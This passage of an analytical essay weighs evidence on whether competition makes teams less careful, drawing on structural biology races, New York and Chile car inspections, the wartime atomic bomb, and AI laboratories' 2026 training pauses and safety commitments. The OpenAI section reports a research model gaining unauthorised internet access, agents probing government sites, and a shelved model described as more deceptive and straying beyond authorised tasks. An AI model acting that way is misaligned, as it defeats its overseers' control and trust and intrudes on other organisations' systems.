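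Hill and Stein avoided this problem in a survey experiment by choosing at random which scenario each scientist read. Structural biologists asked to imagine that a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish a project, while those asked to imagine that one was likely said 11. The second group also scored 3.4 percent lower on planned quality checks. Because they cut the time by about a third but dropped few checks, they may have expected to work harder or put other projects aside. The scenarios were hypothetical, and one in ten of the scientists surveyed replied. Researchers in other fields also said they would hurry if they expected a rival.

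The study supports the conclusion that a likely rival makes a team less careful, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a fifth team to four. The payoffs for these teams are also much milder than in a race that risks a shared disaster. An earlier paper by Hill and Stein, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Later teams also recover about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein's structure again, typically for about $120,000, whereas nobody could repair a catastrophe that way. But the prospect of a catastrophe gives a team a reason for care that a biologist doesn't have, so a rival's effect in an AI race could be larger or smaller.

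### Competition among vehicle inspectors

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state fixes the price, so garages compete by offering better service or by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points, enough to pass about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail.

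The test's rules help show that this was cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing a car's stored error codes, but this also resets some of its sensors. Cars built before 2001 may take the test with two sensors reset, and newer cars with only one, so older cars are easier to pass dishonestly. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of newer ones.

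Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. They report that these facilities did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Their coefficients imply that the pass rate fell by 0.8 points for each neighbour, about nine times the size of the main effect. If these facilities ignored their neighbours and were otherwise comparable, the pass rate should have barely changed. Fleets in crowded areas probably differ from fleets elsewhere, so these facilities are a poor comparison group, and the contrast between older and newer cars is better evidence.

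Competition can matter more than the small effect in New York suggests. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half the markets have only one. When a competitor entered, existing firms' pass rate for older cars rose by nearly 10 points. On the pollution test alone, it rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, roughly halving the failure rate. The rise was largest where the newcomer ended a monopoly. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several firms, they found virtually no effect.

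The government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, so entry was not random. Pass rates also began to rise two quarters before the new firm opened. Barahona and colleagues think that existing firms, which knew about the entry a year ahead, were building a reputation for leniency, but something else may already have been changing in those markets.

These results suggest that, as teams are added, the first rival has the largest effect. The 2013 formula for teams with no information shows the same pattern. With µ = 1 and e = 1, safety falls from 1 to 0.5 when a second team joins, but only from 0.25 to 0.2 when a fifth does. A study comparing AI races with five and six laboratories might therefore find almost no difference in safety, even if competition had already reduced it a lot.

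A garage that inspects emissions has different payoffs from an AI laboratory. It risks losing its licence if it passes a dirty car, but the pollution harms the public and barely affects the garage or its rivals, so the shared loss that restrains teams in the 2013 model is missing. Drivers also want garages to cheat, whereas AI customers often want a system that stays within its instructions. Competition can encourage cheating even when customers don't ask for it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. But the study measured competition by market share and the number of similar cars on sale, and a carmaker's own decisions affect both.

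### The wartime atomic bomb

Conclusions about information are harder to test, because few races leave good records of what each side believed. The race for the atomic bomb is an exception. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and many Allied scientists feared for years that Germany was ahead. But the German authorities decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and their physicists never built a working reactor. Those physicists thought they were ahead, and secret British recordings of them at Farm Hall, a house in England, show their astonishment at the news of Hiroshima. None of the 2013 model's information conditions fits this case, because teams in the model may be ignorant of each other's capabilities but are never systematically wrong about them.

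In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the work. Hans Bethe soon calculated that ignition was practically impossible, and the project went ahead. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the model's terms, enmity was high but below 1, so the scientists had a reason to check even when they thought they were losing.

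The check on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere took a few physicists a short time and did not delay the project, unlike precautions in the 2013 model, where any added safety slows a team down. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished a fuller report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, only in August 1946, a year after the first explosions. They concluded that a reaction was very unlikely to spread, but recommended further work.

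In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader that far ahead would take every precaution, but the Americans did not slow down. They tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered and the day before the Potsdam Conference of Allied leaders began. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard that Germany had given up its own bomb project. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying, while others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan.

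Dangerous practices also continued after the race ended. Two physicists at Los Alamos had fatal accidents with the same plutonium core, one in August 1945 and the other in May 1946, when no rival was close to a bomb.

In the 2013 model, winning is the only reason to hurry. The Americans had other reasons, including the war with Japan and their future position against the Soviet Union. Their conduct after Strasbourg is therefore weak evidence of how much fear of Germany had sped them up before then.

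### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring.

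OpenAI's second pause stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

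The pauses count against the version of the RAND table that assigns a small loss to catastrophe, in which no team would slow down. They don't help much in choosing among the other models, because a team in the 2013 model can take precautions that set it back and still compete, and a leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* slows down alone when the danger is high enough. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, which may be too short for a team to lose much of its lead.

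Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's argument that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. The same decision would be expected whether Anthropic was taking advantage of a rival's restraint or was right that it did not have the same problem.

Several motives other than fear of a shared disaster could explain what OpenAI did:

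- **Regulation.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's safety procedures to Californian and European law. The framework covers some risks from models that evade oversight inside the company, which is close to what happened.
- **Earlier promises.** Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own policy had already committed it to pausing at this level of risk.
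- **Liability.** Models that get into other organisations' systems expose OpenAI to lawsuits. That is a private risk, which restrains a team even in models where a shared disaster does not.
- **Reputation.** Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers.
- **Scarce computing power.** Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of capacity. A company in that position gives up less by pausing its training.
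- **Product quality.** The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers would dislike such a model even if it posed no danger to the world.

Product quality is the strongest rival explanation for shelving the model, and it supports Miles Brundage's objection that many precautions make a system more useful. Product quality explains the pauses less well, since they interrupted training rather than a release. Liability and existing promises seem more relevant to the pauses, but OpenAI's public statements cannot show how much each mattered.

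### Safety work under pressure

Other evidence suggests that competition reduces safety testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to look for dangers in a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. The report measures time spent on safety instead of just release dates, but it still compares two models from different years. Nobody outside the company could check how much of the lost testing time automation had made up for.

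Safety policies show more clearly how companies say they would respond to rivals. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and make it only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that one team's restraint achieves nothing if a rival creates the danger anyway.

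Anthropic made a similar argument. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said he saw little sense in making such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

These are some of the most direct statements that competition weakens commitments to safety, and they come from the companies themselves. But a company may blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway to save money. A weaker promise also doesn't necessarily mean weaker precautions. OpenAI, for example, added expensive monitoring the year after it allowed itself to relax its requirements.

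Competition probably had not eased between OpenAI's short tests in 2025 and its pauses in 2026, but the company's view of the danger had changed, and it had just had a serious incident. Competition is therefore not the only thing that determines how careful a laboratory is. It may still have had a large effect in both years, because without rivals OpenAI might have run longer tests in 2025 and paused for longer in 2026.

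### Calls for pacing and the White House Accord

By September 2026, company leaders were openly discussing a joint slowdown. Axios reports that all the frontier AI companies had signed the letter Pacing the Frontier, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that in late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offering to collaborate but arguing that the proposed measure was easy to game.

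Companies' calls for rivals to slow down are consistent with both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a company that wants mutual restraint would make such calls to reassure its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company might make the same calls while planning to race, because it would still benefit if its rivals slowed down. To tell the two games apart, we need to know whether companies slow down when they can see that others have done so.

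A failure to agree would not settle the matter either, because companies that trusted each other completely might still avoid a deal for legal reasons. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

Leaders may also have commercial reasons for supporting common rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI may believe this is necessary, but a company that already spends time and money on such work also benefits if its rivals have to do the same. Publicly supporting rules could improve its reputation or help it influence future laws.

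The White House Accord of 29 September turned some of these ideas into voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Simple models predict that promises without penalties will change little, as Gan concluded about the Accord. Auditors could make a difference if they let companies see what their rivals are doing early enough to respond. In early December the deadlines had not yet passed, so the companies' behaviour could not confirm either prediction. If the companies do comply, it may be because they fear stricter laws or angering the government.

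The Accord will also be hard to evaluate because all six companies face the same deadline. Developers that did not sign, such as those in China, differ in too many other ways to be a good comparison group. Auditors could support a better study by recording how long each company spent on each safety test and which tests it skipped. Researchers could then compare models that a company finished when a rival was about to release something similar with models that it finished under less pressure. The most useful cases would be those where a late chip delivery or a power failure delayed the rival, because these delays are unrelated to the safety of the company's own model.
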